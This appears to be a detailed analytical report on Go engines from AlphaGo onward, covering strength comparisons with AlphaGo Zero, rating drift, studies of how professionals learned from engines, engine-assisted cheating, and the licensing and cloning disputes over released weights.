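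If another team trains the same network in the same way, its program should end up about as strong. ELF's second network comes closest to meeting this condition. It has 20 blocks of 256 filters, like the three-day AlphaGo Zero, and Tian and colleagues call the two "arguably comparable". But they trained theirs on about 20 million games, four times as many as DeepMind used.

But they had to guess several of DeepMind's settings and could not check the result against the original. Their claim also covers only the 20-block programs. No open project repeated DeepMind's 40-day run with a 40-block network under the same conditions.

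### Matches between open engines

Comparisons among the open engines are much better. At 50 seconds a move, ELF's first network beat Leela Zero's network of 25 April 2018 by 980 games to 18, a lead of about 700 Elo points. According to Uberdude, ELF lost at least one of those games after misreading a ladder. Both programs had trouble with ladders, but he thought Leela Zero handled them better despite being much weaker overall.

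In *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, Wu (2019) tested KataGo against Leela Zero and ELF. He took about every fifth Leela Zero network from number 30 to number 225, added ELF's second network and a series of KataGo's own, and played about 21,000 games. Every program ran 1,600 simulations a move, and komi was 7.5. A little randomness in the first 20 turns kept the games from repeating. KataGo's final network finished ahead of ELF's, but Leela Zero's last few networks were also well ahead of ELF's.

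Wu then played three direct matches against ELF on one V100:

| Conditions | KataGo's wins in 400 games | KataGo's lead in Elo points |
|---|---|---|
| 1,600 simulations a move each | 239 | 69 ± 36 |
| 9 seconds a move, ELF evaluating 16 positions at once | 246 | 81 ± 36 |
| 7.5 seconds a move, ELF evaluating 32 positions at once | 254 | 96 ± 37 |

The ranges overlap so much that the conditions may have made no difference. KataGo was slightly stronger in each match. The two networks were the same size, so the same number of simulations took about the same computation.

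### Equal searches, equal time and equal hardware

The conditions matter much more when the networks differ in size. A simulation with a 40-block network takes about twice as long as one with a 20-block network of the same width, so if each side gets 1,600 simulations, the larger network gets about twice the computation. Such a match is a fair test of which network evaluates each position better, but a match with equal time on one machine tests which program is better to use at home.

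Tian and colleagues measured how much the extra computation improves play. They had ELF's second network play itself, with one side running twice as many simulations, at search sizes from 800 to 25,600. White won 80–90% of games with the doubled search, while Black won only 55–75%, and Black's advantage almost disappeared at the largest sizes. They suspected that playing a network against its own copy distorted the result, because the larger search covers everything the smaller one does. When they played their two networks against each other instead, doubling the search still added about 200 rating points.

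This explains why Leela Zero's network 204 could beat ELF's second network at equal simulations in early 2019 but lose to it at equal time. Leela Zero scored 65% in the first test, which implies a lead of about 108 Elo points, and lost the second 13–7, which implies a deficit of about the same size. The difference of roughly 215 points is close to what doubling ELF's search should produce. Both results could therefore be right, although the second has a wide margin of error because it comes from only twenty games.

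Comparing networks at similar thinking times could also hide the gains from months of training. One contributor to *so basically leela zero has made 0 progress in the last 4mo* gave Leela Zero's network 191 almost the same time as the smaller, older network 157, and the match ended 5–5.

Even a comparison at equal time on one machine depends on the software. A GPU works faster when it evaluates many positions together, but the search then has to choose some of them before it has the results for the others, so it can choose worse positions even as it evaluates more per second. In *A new run of KataGo released*, Wu, posting as lightvector, told users to count simulations but also to check the number of search threads, because too many threads usually weaken the program.

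The largest difference in hardware was between DeepMind and everyone else. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* puts AlphaZero's speed on DeepMind's machine at about 16,000 simulations a second. ELF ran about 1,600 a second on the single V100 it used against the Korean professionals. A tenfold difference is 3.3 doublings, or about 660 points at ELF's rate of 200 points a doubling. KataGo's results suggest about 150 points a doubling, or 500 in total. Both figures may be too high for very deep searches, where extra simulations help less. Even so, an open network could be as good as DeepMind's and still play hundreds of points weaker on a home computer than it would on DeepMind's machine.

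### Ratings on CGOS

The CGOS server has the longest public record of program ratings. *CGOS max rating graph* (Yamashita, 2020) plots the best rating over the years, with GNU Go fixed at 1,800, although the scale still shifts over time. The best rating climbed slowly until 2012, the server was down from then until 2015, and deep learning brought a big jump in 2016.

At the start of 2021, Coulom connected a new Crazy Stone network to CGOS. It beat the version he had connected three years earlier in almost every game, yet its rating was lower (Coulom, 2021, *CGOS rating has drifted a lot*). He then reconnected the old network on the same hardware, and it got a rating of 3,618, down from 4,065 for its original entry. The scale had drifted by about 450 points, more than many of the differences between programs that people wanted to measure.

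Several things probably caused this. Coulom suspected that strong programs sometimes ran out of time against weak ones. If a program loses one game in a hundred to GNU Go that way, its results against GNU Go alone imply a rating of only about 2,600, however well it plays. He also noticed that most of the old Monte Carlo programs, which beat GNU Go but lost to the neural networks, had gone. Their intermediate strength had let ratings climb in steps. Yamashita (2021) added in the thread *CGOS source on github* that the server had gone through three eras, led by Zen, Leela Zero and KataGo, and that programs from different eras had played few games against each other.

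Yamashita recalculated the ratings to test these ideas. "ELF" here is its second network, held to 800 simulations a move.

| Games counted | Best program | ELF | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| all 731,369 | 4,762 | 3,686 | 1,076 |
| without losses on time | 5,245 | 4,005 | 1,240 |
| also without games between versions of the same program | 4,958 | 3,855 | 1,103 |

Time losses made up only 1.4% of the games, but removing them raised ELF's rating by 319 points. The gap at the top changed less, from 1,076 to at most 1,240. ELF's search was very short and the best program's was not, so the gap does not measure the difference between their networks. In *Home-made Elo ratings for some engines*, xela complained that it was very hard to find out what hardware and settings the programs on CGOS used.

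Engines also violate the main assumption of the Elo system, that one number can describe each player. A Crazy Stone network running just 15 simulations a move on an ordinary processor beat a late Leela Zero network twice, both times because of similar ladders. Wu gave the "flying dagger", a very complicated corner sequence, as another example. Some pairs of programs play it in as many as 30% of their games, and one of them may choose the same losing variation every time.

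Wu thought there was "a good chance" that AlphaGo Zero and Master would also have mishandled the flying dagger, which is rare in their self-play games. If so, a modern engine could beat AlphaGo Zero by repeatedly steering it into that opening, without being much stronger in general. Wu suggested starting test games from a wide selection of professional positions instead of an empty board. That would reduce the effect of a single trap, but it would not solve the problem with ladders.

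### The lag in months

The table gives the time from four DeepMind events to results elsewhere. A dash means the result came too early or fell clearly short of the milestone.

| Stage and result | From the first AlphaGo paper, 27 January 2016 | From the Lee Sedol match, 15 March 2016 | From Master's online games, 4 January 2017 | From the AlphaGo Zero paper, 18 October 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
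| Second developer: Fine Art beats Park Junghwan 5–1, 28 November 2016 | 10.1 | 8.5 | – | – |
| Second developer: Fine Art begins winning about 90% against champions, 14 February 2017 | 12.6 | 11.0 | – | – |
| Second developer: Fine Art beats Ke Jie at two stones, 17 January 2018 | 23.7 | 22.1 | 12.4 | 3.0 |
| Open release: ELF OpenGo, 2 May 2018 | 27.1 | 25.6 | 15.9 | 6.4 |
| Open release: PhoenixGo, 11 May 2018 | 27.4 | 25.9 | 16.2 | 6.7 |
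| Consumer use: ELF's network on volunteers' computers, 4 May 2018 | 27.2 | 25.6 | 15.9 | 6.5 |
| Open release: ELF's second network, 13 February 2019 | 36.6 | 35.0 | 25.3 | 15.9 |

ELF had the shortest lag of any open release, coming out 196 days after the AlphaGo Zero paper. PhoenixGo took 205 days. These lags measure how quickly a well-equipped team could use the published method, not how long DeepMind had been ahead, because Master was already using most of that method when it began playing online on 29 December 2016. Counting from that date adds more than nine months and puts ELF's release 16 months behind. The AlphaGo Zero paper doesn't date its two training runs, so nobody outside DeepMind can measure the lag from when AlphaGo Zero itself reached full strength.

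The lag behind the first AlphaGo also depends on whether it is counted from the win over Fan Hui or from the publication of that win. DeepMind kept the result private for more than three months, so Tencent could not have reacted to it until January 2016. Counting from publication is better for studying copying, while counting from the win is better for studying how long one company had the capability to itself.

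The lag depends just as much on the strength required. Roughly 8 to 11 months after the Lee Sedol match, Fine Art had done at least as well against players of Lee's class as AlphaGo had. It took about a year after Master's online games to show that it was far stronger than such players, by giving them two stones. That year is the best estimate of how long DeepMind was alone in having a clearly superhuman program, though Fine Art may have reached that level before it played the two-stone games. It is unknown whether Fine Art had caught up with Master.

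The stages were close together in 2018. Two days after Facebook's release, the Leela Zero project was using ELF's network in test matches on volunteers' home computers. That is the earliest date for consumer use, and only for people willing to install a program and convert a file. An ordinary graphics card searched far fewer positions in the same time than the GPU used to beat the professionals, so a home user had to wait longer for the same quality of play.

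All of these figures measure the lag behind what DeepMind had shown in public, so a rival that matched the published results could still be behind DeepMind's latest program. According to a December 2018 ChessBase report quoted in the thread about the *Science* paper, Hassabis said that DeepMind already had a stronger AlphaZero than the one it had just described.

### When open engines passed AlphaGo Zero

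The lag depends on which version of AlphaGo Zero is used for comparison. Open engines probably reached the level of the three-day version between May 2018 and the middle of 2019, 6 to 20 months after DeepMind's publication. This estimate assumes that networks of the same size and similar training are about equally strong. ELF's first network was about 150 points weaker than its second, which Tian and colleagues considered comparable to DeepMind's. KataGo and Leela Zero both overtook ELF during 2019.

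The 40-day version was much stronger. Its rating of 5,185 is 685 to 835 points above the two readings for the three-day version, although the difference in thinking time inflates that gap. A careful test would require an open engine to be about 800 points stronger than ELF's second network when using a similar amount of computation.

Probably no open engine met that standard before mid-2019. Early that year the best networks were roughly level with ELF, and KataGo's later lead was under 100 points. Leela Zero's last networks led by more at equal simulations, but about 200 points of any such lead came from the extra computation their 40 blocks required.

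KataGo had almost certainly met the 800-point target by late 2022. In the tests in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, KataGo's then-current network with 512 simulations rated about 940 points above the network from Wu's paper with 1,600. The older network was already slightly stronger than ELF's second network. By the appendix's estimates, 512 simulations with the new network took about two-thirds as much computation as 1,600 with a network of ELF's size. KataGo's ratings come partly from games between its own versions, so the true lead may be smaller, but the target is probably too high as well.

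Other programs therefore caught up with the full AlphaGo Zero at some point between mid-2019 and late 2022, about 20 months to five years after publication, and most likely in 2020 or 2021. KataGo finished its first 40-block run in June 2020. By January 2021 a 40-block KataGo network led the CGOS list, more than 1,000 points above ELF, although ELF's short search accounts for part of that gap. The estimate assumes similar hardware on both sides. A player with a single home graphics card would have needed an even better network to beat AlphaGo Zero on DeepMind's machine.

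## Consumer software and its traces in human play

From May 2018 anyone with a good graphics card could run a superhuman Go program at home. An engine only exchanges text commands, so most players also needed a program to show its analysis on a board. Few records show how quickly players took up those programs, but researchers have used the large record of professional games to work out when players began to learn from engines.

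### Boards, review sites and apps

Lizzie, a free program that displays Leela Zero's analysis, was an early example. *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making* (Shin, Kim and Kim, 2020) describes how Lizzie marks the engine's candidate moves with coloured circles, each showing an estimated chance of winning. The player can follow the engine's predicted sequence after any of these moves, or try a different move and see how much it lowers the estimated chance of winning. Unlike DeepMind's teaching tool, Lizzie could analyse any position from a player's own games.

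Sabaki and KaTrain are also free and do much the same job. Sabaki is a general Go board that connects to different engines, and KaTrain comes with KataGo included. Review websites such as AI Sensei run the engine on their own servers, so customers need only a browser, which can be on a phone.

The table lists the main ways to get a strong program. A dash means that no reliable figure has been found. None has been found for the early prices of review sites or Golaxy subscriptions either.

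| Program | Available from | Price | Hardware | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crazy Stone Deep Learning | May 2016 | about $80 | PC with four processor cores | 7 dan on KGS |
| Leela, with a neural network | February 2017 | free | home PC | strong amateur or better |
| Leela Zero | October 2017 (code only) | free | graphics card | beating some professionals by March 2018 |
| ELF's network, run in Leela Zero | 4 May 2018 | free | graphics card | superhuman, given enough time per move |
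| PhoenixGo | 11 May 2018 | free | one graphics card | professional, by its team's estimate |
| Golaxy | October 2018 | free for a year to European professionals | – | superhuman |
| KataGo | 2019 | free | a standard gaming PC by 2020 | superhuman |

*How Does Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (Choi, Kang and colleagues, 2023) gives an earlier date for superhuman consumer software, counting Leela, Pascutto's older program, as better than the best professionals from its February 2017 update. Leela's later loss to AQ counts against that, since AQ was not close to superhuman either.

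May 2018 therefore remains the best date for enthusiasts, but the date for ordinary players is less exact. In 2020, Egri-Nagy and Törmänen wrote that a standard gaming PC was enough for superhuman play and analysis.

KataGo is still free in 2026. The American Go teacher Nate Morse told Lantz, in *Go Lives*, that many professionals practise against it on their own. Morse sets it to give him 35 extra points so that he can play a normal game without handicap stones and still have a chance. He thinks players took to KataGo because it estimates the score in points, as they do. Golaxy had offered that earlier, but to far fewer people.

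### Who had access first

China's national team began training with Fine Art, a superhuman program, in April 2018, about a month before the public could download one. The team's advantage may have begun earlier, because leading players had been playing against Fine Art on the Fox server since 2016. But opponents saw only its moves, and no evidence has turned up that professionals could use it to analyse their own games before April 2018. Morse says any professional can still challenge Fine Art on Fox with a two-stone handicap, at a minute a move, and it wins about 90% of those games.

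At the start of October 2018, Golaxy's developer gave European professionals a year's use of the program for study. According to Kachanovskyi, the program had already been the European team's "main coach" at that year's Chinese C League. A player uploaded a game and chose one, three or ten seconds of analysis for each move.

By then, access to Golaxy was less of a privilege than it sounds, because anyone could download ELF OpenGo. Golaxy gave its chosen users points estimates and probably somewhat stronger play, but free engines were good enough that Kachanovskyi invited readers to compare his Golaxy review with Leela's.

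Choi and colleagues report that South Korea's national team trained with Leela Zero, which was also available to the public. They quote Shin Jinseo, ranked first in the world in 2020, as saying he had used an engine since 2017 to study moves and predict his opponents' openings. He did not name the engine. No public engine was superhuman in 2017, so he either started with a weaker program or had private access to a better one.

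### AlphaGo's moves and Leela Zero's evaluations

Players began imitating AlphaGo well before they had a comparable program. In April 2017, Baker and Fan wrote in *Innovations of AlphaGo* that players of all levels were testing new moves after seeing its games. The next month, Ke Jie invaded a corner at the 3-3 point on the seventh move of a game against AlphaGo. Spectators gasped because AlphaGo was the only player known to do this so early, according to *The Alpha and Omega of Go* (The World of Chinese, 2017).

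Shin, Kim and Kim tested whether such imitation improved anyone's play. They collected 30,995 games between 357 South Korean professionals from January 2014 to March 2020, with about 1.3 million moves. For each position they had Leela Zero choose its own move, then estimate the chance of winning after that move and after the one the professional had played. They call the difference the Human-AI Gap:

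gap = V(after the engine's move) − V(after the human's move),

where V is Leela Zero's estimate for the player who is moving. If the engine's move leads to a 54% chance of winning and the professional's to 51%, the gap is three percentage points. It averaged 3.49 points over the whole sample, but the median was only 1.68, because a few bad mistakes raise the average.

The researchers divided the games into three periods. In the first, players could learn only from other people. In the second, which began on 15 March 2016, they could also learn from AlphaGo's moves. The third began on 25 October 2017 with the publication of Leela Zero, which let players see evaluations and planned replies as well. The gap hardly changed during the 19 months of the second period. In the third, it fell clearly for the first 50 moves, but moves 51 to 140 were no better than before AlphaGo.

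Military service provided a comparison group. Most South Korean men must serve for 18 to 24 months before they are 29. Players in the army could enter at most one tournament a month, and they had little time and no powerful computer for studying with an engine. Shin and colleagues compared them with players who were not serving:

| Period | Extra change in the gap for players with access | Standard error |
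|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo's moves only | −0.076 points | 0.133 |
| after Leela Zero's release | −0.278 points | 0.094 |

Only the second result is statistically significant. Military service might itself make players worse, so the researchers ran the same test on players who had served in 2015, before AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol. They found no significant effect.

This is good evidence that access to engines helped. It is weaker evidence that seeing evaluations helped more than seeing moves, because the estimate for the AlphaGo-only period is so imprecise that an improvement of 0.34 points, more than was measured later, would still fit the data. The trend among all the players, which was nearly flat for 19 months and then fell, is better evidence for the role of evaluations.

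The starting date of the third period is also too early, because Leela Zero needed months of training before it could beat professionals. Meanwhile, players had other new material to study, including AlphaGo Zero's games and DeepMind's teaching tool. The gap narrowed gradually, which fits better with Leela Zero becoming useful over the course of 2018 than on a single day.

In their second paper, *Human Learning from Artificial Intelligence* (2021), Shin, Kim and Kim reached the same conclusion from the same games, so the paper is not an independent test. Lee Sedol gives more credit to the games AI has played, writing in *8 years later* (Lee, 2024) that students can learn far more by studying them. He was not comparing games with analysis, though, and by 2024 students had both.

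### Better moves and a narrower choice of openings

Choi and colleagues used Leela Zero to evaluate 749,190 opening moves by 1,241 professionals from every major Go country, in 24,973 games played from 2015 to 2019. The computation took about three months. Before Leela's update in February 2017, the average move in the first 30 lowered the player's chance of winning by 2.47 percentage points compared with Leela Zero's choice. After the update, the average loss was 0.756 points smaller, a 30.5% improvement.

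This result is compatible with the flat trend in the Korean data until October 2017. About four-fifths of the later period in the study by Choi and colleagues falls after that month, so the average mostly reflects 2018 and 2019. When they allowed for a trend, they estimated a gain of only about 0.22 points in the first full quarter after Leela's update, growing by about 0.12 points each quarter after that. The 0.22 estimate comes from a straight line fitted to all the later quarters, so it does not show that players improved as soon as the update came out.

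Their comparisons between groups suggest that the players who used engines most improved most. Players under 27 improved by 0.20 to 0.27 points more than older ones. Chinese and South Korean professionals improved more than Japanese ones, who had less exposure to the programs. Younger players also matched the engine's first choice more often and made fewer large mistakes. Their advantage over older players shrank when the researchers included later moves, falling to 0.05 points over the first 180 moves. As a check, the researchers looked for an improvement after the 2015 release of Crazy Stone, which was far weaker than a professional, and found none.

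*Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) is the longest study of move quality, covering games from 1950 to 2021. The researchers used KataGo to judge more than 5.8 million moves from the first 60 of each game. Move quality changed little for 66 years, then rose sharply after 2016–17. After AlphaGo, games also began to diverge at an earlier move from every previous game in the study's collection.

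The moves that made these departures improved by 1.11 points, compared with 0.60 for other moves. They went from 0.61 points worse than the others to 0.09 points worse, so new moves were now nearly as good as familiar ones on average. This is consistent with players trying out good ideas from engines. It does not establish that novelty itself caused the improvement, although the paper's title suggests that it can.

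Shin and colleagues also examined whether players were simply memorising the engine's moves. About 40% of human moves matched KataGo's first choice, but the other 60% had improved too. Players also improved on moves 21 to 50, by which point 99% of games had left all known sequences, and in their replies to opponents who had just departed from KataGo's first choice. These results make pure memorisation unlikely. However, programs like Lizzie display several good moves at once, so a player may have learned a move from an engine even if it was not KataGo's first choice.

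Memorisation clearly plays some part. In 2026 Shin Jinseo won two of three games against KataGo with a two-stone handicap. Morse says that in the second game Shin played a notoriously complicated corner sequence without a mistake because he had memorised KataGo's answers. Ke Jie had lost to Fine Art at the same handicap in January 2018, but the two results are not a fair measure of human progress, because KataGo did not search during Shin's turns and, Morse thinks, played less aggressively than it should when giving a handicap.

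Professionals also came to rely on fewer openings. Choi, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *The dual edges of AI*, examined nearly 70,000 professional games from 2003 to 2021 and recorded the first eight alternating moves in a corner. The four most common sequences made up 8–13% of the total before 2017, then rose to as much as 37%. One sequence that almost nobody had played reached 18.7%. By 2021 the ten most common sequences accounted for 66.8% of those started by players in the top tenth of the rankings and 52.6% of those started by players in the bottom tenth.

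Players also spent less time on these corner sequences and more on the later part of the game, which Choi and colleagues attribute to preparation at home. A professional who plays an engine's opening quickly and well has probably been studying with one. Tournaments between programs can't provide this evidence of private use, because they measure only what a program can do on the machine its developers bring.

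### What else could explain the changes

Players copied the engines' style, so an engine used as the judge may rate their moves higher for resembling its own, whether or not the new habits win games. The risk is greatest when Leela Zero evaluates South Koreans who trained with it. KataGo provides a partial check, but it learned by a similar method and may favor many of the same moves.

The results of games between humans are a better check because they don't depend on an engine's evaluation. In the Korean games, winners had an average gap of 3.43 points and losers 3.88, so the measure reflects something that helps people win. Younger professionals won 53.1% of their games against older ones in 2015 and 2016, and 58.5% from 2017 to 2019. After adjusting for other differences between the players, Choi and colleagues attribute 2.4 percentage points to the period after Leela's update. They estimate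 that better opening moves explain about a fifth of that effect.

Some changes had also begun before AlphaGo. Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues (2026), in *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go*, used KataGo to measure how much the fate of one part of the board depends on the others. In professional games, this interdependence was fairly stable from 1980 to 2007, then rose to a peak in 2016–2019. They note that the rise began around the time of early Monte Carlo programs such as Crazy Stone. Those programs are unlikely to have taught professionals much, since they still needed handicaps of several stones in 2015. Some other change, perhaps in how players shared their research, probably started the trend, and that change may have continued to influence play after 2016 alongside engines.

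Findings about openings depend on which moves researchers count. Beheim (2025), in *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI*, analysed 118,348 games played since 1600 and found that AI caused only a modest, brief disruption. A research review, *Collective creativity in hybrid societies* (2026), adds that the variety of openings peaked in the early 1980s and declined as the community shifted from many small groups of players to a few large ones. But Beheim studied the first two moves, and players can keep those while adopting an engine's corner sequence a few moves later. The sudden concentration in corner sequences came after about 15 stable years, so a gradual change in the community does not explain it well.

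Engines also changed how professionals trained together. Players used to replay their games in groups and argue about where they had made mistakes. Shin Jinseo said that this became almost meaningless once an engine could point out the mistakes. The studies measure the combined effect of gaining an engine and giving up some of that discussion, so they show how much players improved but don't isolate how much they learned from the engine.

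The two studies that measure the improvement most closely end in 2019 and March 2020, so the pandemic cannot explain the main results. It matters more for the studies that run to 2021, because many games had moved online by then. Players could more easily get secret help from an engine online, and undetected cheating would look like an improvement in human play.

### Cheating as evidence of private use

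In the clearest case, in September 2020, a 13-year-old professional used an engine against a 33-year-old top player in the round of 32 of an online tournament with $175,000 in total prize money. Her unusually strong play made people suspicious, and she confessed in November.

In the 2020 study, Shin and colleagues compared that game with the other 51 of her career. Over the first 50 moves, her average gap was 1.02 points, versus 2.35 in the other games. The medians were much closer, at 0.60 and 0.75, so the main sign of the engine's help was the absence of large mistakes. The researchers already knew which game to examine, so their test did not measure how often the method would wrongly flag an honest player.

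Egri-Nagy and Törmänen describe other cases from online servers in 2020, in which no one confessed. A professional reviewed four games and judged that three probably involved cheating. In one of them, White played almost perfectly until move 86, when White's estimated chance of winning reached 98%, and then began to make slack moves, as many engines do when they are far ahead. Four of White's earlier moves matched KataGo's choices in positions where a human could have considered many plans.

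Another sign is a constant delay of perhaps five seconds before every move, however obvious, while the cheater copies the position into the engine and waits. A careful cheater can vary the delay and sometimes choose a slightly worse move. According to Egri-Nagy and Törmänen, players reported that cheaters had filled the top ranks of Asian servers and pushed strong humans down, but this remains hearsay. The confession is firmer evidence, and it shows that by September 2020 a 13-year-old could get enough help from an engine to play well above her usual level against a leading professional.

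## Released weights, derived engines and cloning disputes

Until May 2018, anyone who wanted a superhuman Go program had to train one. Facebook and Tencent then released trained weights, which newcomers could use as a starting point. Training ELF's second network took about 88 years of GPU time, but downloading it takes minutes. Many later programs are derived engines, meaning that their developers built them from another program's code, weights or generated games.

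Starting from released weights now saves less than it once did, because training has become much cheaper. According to KataGo's instructions, a well-tuned run on one top-end gaming graphics card could possibly reach superhuman strength from scratch within a few months. Using released weights still avoids that wait and the risk that the run fails.

### Four ways to derive an engine

The most familiar way to derive one engine from another is to copy its code. SAI, for example, is a declared fork (a separately developed copy) of Leela Zero that handles different values of komi. Copied source code tends to keep details that two programmers are unlikely to invent independently, such as an arbitrary constant or a bug. Anyone can look for these if both programs' source code is public. If one developer publishes only the compiled program, an investigator has to reconstruct its logic from machine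 instructions, which takes much longer and makes the findings easier to dispute.

A developer can also run released weights under a new name. This leaves the clearest trace, because a network consists of millions of numbers that a second training run would not reproduce. The quickest test is to compare hashes, short codes computed from a file's contents. Leela Zero's server identified its networks by hash. But the hash changes completely if anyone alters or reformats the file. When volunteers converted ELF's first network for use in Leela Zero, a faulty attempt and a working one had different hashes, although both came from the same weights.

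A more reliable test is to run both networks on the same positions, without search, and compare their outputs. For each position, a network outputs 362 move probabilities and an estimated chance of winning. If all of these match to several decimal places in a few dozen positions, the networks are almost certainly the same.

Further training makes this test less useful, because it changes the answers. According to its release page, Facebook updated ELF's first network by training it on about 250,000 more batches of positions. Uberdude (2018), in *Learning Elfish*, reported that the original gave Black a 49.2% chance of winning on the empty board and the update about 52%. AlphaGo and Leela Zero's network 157 gave nearly the same figure, 46.7% and 46.5%, although neither started from the other's weights. An investigator who has both files can compare the weights one by one instead. A short period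 of further training usually leaves the weights fairly close to where they started, while nothing makes two separately trained networks store similar features in the same places.

Training on another engine's games leaves the faintest trace. The new program may share no code or weights with the older one, and its network may be a different size, so only habits of play carry over. The best evidence of such training is a record of the data used. The small network vibego was released with such a record. Its developer trained it to imitate one of KataGo's public networks on positions from KataGo's archive, and credits KataGo.

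### What similar moves can prove

Some programs play only on servers or in tournaments, so outsiders can compare only their moves. In *Analysis of Pro vs Elf with LeelaElf*, Uberdude tried such a comparison on two programs whose relationship he already knew. Facebook had published 12 of ELF's games against professionals, along with ELF's evaluations. He checked one of the games using ELF's weights, which volunteers had converted for Leela Zero.

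In the part of the game that he studied, the converted version missed only one significant good move that ELF had found. When he had it search that position six more times, with 80,000 playouts each, it chose ELF's move every time. Both versions missed the same way to kill a group. They mostly agreed about which of the professional's moves were mistakes, but differed somewhat on how serious the mistakes were.

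A single disagreement over a move doesn't show that two programs have different networks. Agreement is also hard to interpret, because strong programs often agree on good moves. Suppose two runs of one network choose the same move in 90% of positions, and two unrelated engines do so in 75%. In 200 positions, that means about 180 matches for the first pair and 150 for the second, a difference too large to attribute to chance. But nobody knows the right percentages in advance. They depend on the positions and the search time, and an engine that learned from another's games could fall anywhere between the two figures.

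Shared mistakes are stronger evidence of copying than shared good moves, but they can also arise without it. ELF, Leela Zero, Golaxy and Fine Art all misjudge large ring-shaped groups, probably because they learned in similar ways. During training, Leela Zero and AlphaGo Zero both preferred a loose connection before switching to a solid one, even though Leela Zero's developers never had AlphaGo Zero's weights. Similar play may be a reason to ask a developer for source code or training records, but it isn't enough to accuse anyone of copying.

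### Licences for code and weights

Code and weights need separate permission, and developers do not always give the same permission for both.

| Program | Code | Weights | Can a company sell a closed version? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leela Zero | GPL, version 3 or later | public domain | no, but it can use the networks in a closed program of its own |
| ELF OpenGo | BSD | BSD | yes, if it keeps the copyright notice |
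| PhoenixGo | BSD | no separate terms in the project's instructions | yes for the code, unclear for the weights |
| KataGo | MIT-style | MIT-style | yes, if it keeps the copyright notice |

The GPL, or GNU General Public License, allows anyone to sell a program but requires the seller to supply the source code, including any changes, under the same licence. Leela Zero's licence also lets developers distribute modified versions combined with certain NVIDIA libraries. A company can sell Leela Zero with its own closed-source graphical board, since a program that only exchanges text commands with the engine generally counts as separate. The BSD and MIT licences require little more than a copyright notice. Facebook (2018) announced that its BSD licence covered both the ELF OpenGo code and the model.

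In the European Go Federation's 2018 interview *Gian-Carlo Pascutto*, Leela Zero's developer said he had put the networks and data in the public domain. He did not mind if someone made "something really nice" with them and wanted to charge for the work. He had made no money from Leela Zero himself. Tencent asked projects that used PhoenixGo to consider mentioning it, but did not require it.

Even people who know these projects can confuse the terms. Tanksley and Wunsch write that Leela Chess Zero's software is in the public domain, although it is under the GPL. In Uberdude's forum thread about ELF's release, Mike Novack warned that open code does not imply open data, just as a book does not lose its copyright because its author used a free word processor. He saw nothing wrong with giving away a program and charging for its trained network. Uberdude replied that he had chosen the word order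 deliberately when he called Leela Zero "free and open source".

A licence also doesn't give anyone the means to train a network again. In *Concerns to software freedom when packaging deep-learning based appications* (2018), a mailing-list discussion among developers of the free operating system Debian, Lumin argued that large companies would control the freedom to modify and reproduce very deep networks even if the weights were under the GPL. The maintainer of Debian's Leela Zero package replied that the package contained no weights. That answered the complaint about the package, but Lumin's broader point was sound in 2018, when few people could afford a full training run.

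Another team can use published training games to train a network of a different size or design, which it usually cannot do with weights alone. When Facebook AI Research released ELF's 20 million games and 1,500 intermediate networks in 2019, it said this would reduce the computing power others needed, because self-play takes more hardware than any other part of training. KataGo has published the networks and training data from its three early runs and its volunteer run. PhoenixGo's release included neither training code nor games.

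### ELF's games in Leela Zero

The first version of ELF's free weights that volunteers converted lost so badly that the Leela Zero project cancelled the match. A corrected version beat Leela Zero's best network 402–29, according to 361points' *Facebook ELF Influence On LeelaZero Opening Patterns*. It then won 94% and 89% of its games against two improved networks.

The project kept its own smaller networks rather than adopting ELF's and training it further, and it added games played with ELF's weights to its training data. Facebook did not publish its own training games until February 2019, so the ELF games added before then must have come from other people running the released network.

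Some volunteers thought that using ELF games undermined Leela Zero's purpose. In *so basically leela zero has made 0 progress in the last 4mo*, splee99 argued that "even Leela zero has to use ELF games" to make reasonable progress, and doubted that pure self-play could teach a program good opening strategy in a practical number of games. However, ELF had also learned from self-play, so using its games was not evidence that a program needs human knowledge, though it did end Leela Zero's value as an independent replication.

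It is harder to tell what Leela Zero learned from ELF. 361points counted the corner sequences in games between successive Leela Zero networks. Until 20 May, a corner invasion at the 3-3 point was the most common choice. In the next network it fell to tenth place, and a day later to twelfth. The author did not know whether the training had included ELF's games and did not settle on a cause for the drop. Later in the year, Uberdude noticed that Leela Zero was still becoming more like ELF. Its newer networks answered an approach to one corner by approaching another, as ELF did, whereas network 157 had defended quietly.

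Both changes are consistent with Leela Zero copying ELF's play, but Leela Zero was also getting stronger and might have found the same moves on its own. Separating the two explanations would require repeating the training without ELF's games and comparing the openings.

Pascutto said ELF's results showed his team roughly where Leela Zero would end up, and that ELF's weaknesses suggested changes that made Leela Zero better at handicap games.

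### KataGo's improvements, shared and private

KataGo's networks have passed back and forth between the project and its users. In March 2026 KataGo uploaded a strong network that a contributor called hzy had trained with a new method, mostly on the project's public data. A company, ZhiziGo, sponsored the work. In April the project began using a larger network from hzy and ZhiziGo, also built from KataGo's games, to generate better training games.

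Other users waited before sharing their improvements. KataGo's *Extra Networks* page lists FD3, a network that several competitive users had privately trained further and were using in 2024. The public could not download it until April 2025. KataGo's developers thought it was probably as strong as their official networks in normal games, or slightly stronger, so tournament opponents who relied on the official network may have unknowingly been at a small disadvantage. KataGo's licence permits this kind of private use.

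### The finding against Rybka

The best-documented disputes over copied engines come from chess. Pascutto, who wrote chess programs before he turned to Go, told the European Go Federation that repeated plagiarism had made computer chess less interesting as a competition. The most famous case began with Fruit, which the French programmer Fabien Letouzey released under the GPL. *Neural Networks for Chess* (Klein, 2022) describes its code as clean and well written. Fruit came second in the 2005 World Computer Chess Championship, and many programmers studied it, including Pascutto. He said he learned from it that testing everything mattered far more than complicated ideas.

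Rybka, a commercial program by Vasik Rajlich, won the championship every year from 2007 to 2010. The International Computer Games Association (ICGA), which organised the championship, investigated after complaints that Rajlich had copied from Fruit. Its rules required developers to enter their own work and to say who wrote any game-playing code they had taken from others. In June 2011 the ICGA found that Rybka was plagiarised, took away its titles and banned Rajlich for life.

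Rajlich had openly said he studied Fruit and took many ideas from it, but he denied that Rybka contained other people's game-playing code. He refused to give the investigators his source code, so they worked from the compiled program. Klein calls the resulting evidence of a GPL violation circumstantial and says the case is still controversial. Letouzey never sued, so no court has decided whether Rajlich broke the licence.

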